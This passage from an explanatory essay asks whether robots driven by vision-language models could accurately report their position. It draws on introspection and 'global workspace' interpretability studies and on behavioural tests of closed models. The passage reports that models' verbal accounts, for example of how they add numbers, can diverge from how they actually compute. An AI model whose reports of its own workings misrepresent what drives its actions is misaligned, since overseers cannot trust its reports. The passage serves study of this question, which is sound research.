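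Later work on models with published weights found a similar but limited ability. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) report in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models can detect an anomaly without reliably identifying its content, and that their wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete words. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found modest detection rates with no false alarms. In their experiments, base models, which have only learned to predict text, lacked the ability, and it emerged during the later training that turns them into assistants. Further training to control a robot might strengthen or weaken it, so researchers would have to test each VLA separately.

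A robot with the same limitation might detect that someone had tampered with its position estimate but be unable to say which way the estimate had moved. However, it doesn't need introspection to answer "Where are you?", because that question is about the world. It can answer from its estimate without representing that it has one, just as people can point to a chair without knowing anything about their visual cortex. The 20% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a robot could correctly report its position.

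None of these experiments involved a spatial estimate or a body. The injections were also artificial, as Lindsey acknowledges, because models never encounter anything like them in training.

### Speech and action from the same activations

In some robots, words and movements both depend on the activations of a single vision-language model, so the spatial model and the verbal report may be only partly separate.

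A July 2026 study from Anthropic found a partial separation of this kind inside a language model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

Here h(ℓ, t) stands for the activations in layer ℓ at position t in the text, and h(final, t′) stands for the activations in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The average over a thousand texts describes how a small change in the earlier activations usually affects the later ones. Combining this average with the weights the model uses to score each word gives a direction in the activations for that word. The researchers could then read which words' directions were active, or swap one for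 another.

These directions accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations but had a large effect on what the model reported. In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the code for each possible answer into the part that lay along the word directions and the rest. When they swapped the first part for the matching part of another answer's code, that other answer appeared among the model's top five choices in 59% of trials. When they instead swapped the rest, which made up about 93% of the code's variance, the other answer appeared there in only 5%.

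The experiment most relevant to navigation concerned the length of a line of text. When a model continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it has to track how far along the line it is, like the corridor robot that has to stop at 8 m. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in about the right place, but the directions for number words were not noticeably active while it did so. When the researchers asked how many characters the line contained, these directions became active and the model answered "46". Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65", but didn't change where the model broke the line. The results were similar across 11 passages.

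The equivalent in the corridor experiment would be a robot that stops in the right place but gives a shifted answer. The line-break result is good evidence that a single network can use a quantity to act without putting it in the form that its answers depend on. But Gurnee and colleagues changed only the reportable form. Someone would also have to change the count that determines the line break and then ask the model how long the line is. If the answer changed too, the reportable count would be a copy of the one that determines the line break, and the two would normally agree.

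Position in a building may work differently, because models get a lot of practice at breaking lines, and Gurnee and colleagues found that less routine tasks relied much more on the word directions. Suppressing the most active of these directions brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero but barely affected tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. It also harmed maths less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it could reread the intermediate results. A robot might similarly steer round a chair without using anything it could readily report, but use reportable information to plan a detour through the dining room.

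The method would also miss much of what a map contains. It finds directions only for concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so it can't find one for "two metres behind the sofa". It lists active words without showing how they are related, so a researcher who sees "cup", "plate" and "left" can't tell which object is on the left.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that words have this special role because words are all the model can produce. If so, the widely used activations in a network that also produces movements might be less tied to words. Researchers could test this by averaging the effect of a VLA's activations on its later words and, separately, on its later movements. If the direction for the word "left" overlapped heavily with the direction for turning left, editing one would disturb the other, and the corridor experiment couldn't cleanly separate them.

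Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran into a related problem in BAGEL and Janus-Pro, which use a shared language network to interpret and generate images. They could use probes to read spatial information from the activations associated with interpreting images, but removing the directions they tried from those activations damaged performance in general. Editing a robot's position estimate could do the same, so researchers should also check how the edit affects tasks unrelated to space.

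The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare Gurnee and colleagues' results with cases in which people act in one way and describe their actions in another (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). One of their examples is that visual illusions can change what people report without necessarily changing how they move, but a large preregistered study failed to reproduce this finding. A better comparison is their point that language models' accounts of how they add numbers have little to do with how they get the answer. They also list the lack of a body among the differences between these models and people. Gurnee and colleagues did not test spatial position in an embodied agent, so it is still unknown whether a robot's position estimate is separable from its words in this way.

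### Models that outsiders can't open

Anthropic's researchers could run these experiments on Claude because they had access to its activations. Outsiders don't have that access to Claude or to most of the strongest models from other companies. They can try to repeat the results on models with published weights, as Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind did for some of Gurnee and colleagues' findings, but an open model may differ from a closed one in design and training.

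Researchers can study closed models only through behavioural tests. Levental ran the grid experiment through the companies' websites, which may resize or compress images before the model receives them, and claims only that models behave "as if" they have two pathways. Results can also vary between runs. Gemini began to fail when about 35% of the cells were filled in one run, and at 21% in another. Researchers therefore need to repeat trials and record the exact model version, though the company may not keep that version available.

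Behavioural tests can still measure how accurate an agent's reports are and whether it copes with a blocked route. Someone without access to an agent's activations can often edit the notes in its log and see whether its movements or answers change. Some companies hide a model's stated reasoning, so outsiders can't replace that reasoning the way Trinh and colleagues did in DeepThinkVLA, but they can still vary the images and instructions.

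Researchers can also look for a disagreement between movement and report without examining the network's internals. Much of the evidence about D.F. came from comparing how she turned her hand with how she described a slot. Similarly, a researcher could place a closed VLM agent in a simulated room and have one copy turn to face a goal while another states the angle. Suppose that, over hundreds of trials, the turns are off by 10° on average and the answers by 50°. If no simple rescaling of the answers removes the difference, the turns must depend on information that the answers leave out or distort.

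An agent trained on language usually moves by writing a command, such as "turn left 40 degrees", so its turns and its answers are both text, and a difference between them might come from the wording. To rule this out, a researcher would need to ask for the angle in several ways and check that the gap between turns and answers is much larger than the differences among the answers. Even then, the agent might have one good estimate that it puts into words badly, or separate estimates for turning and answering. Telling these apart would require access to its activations.
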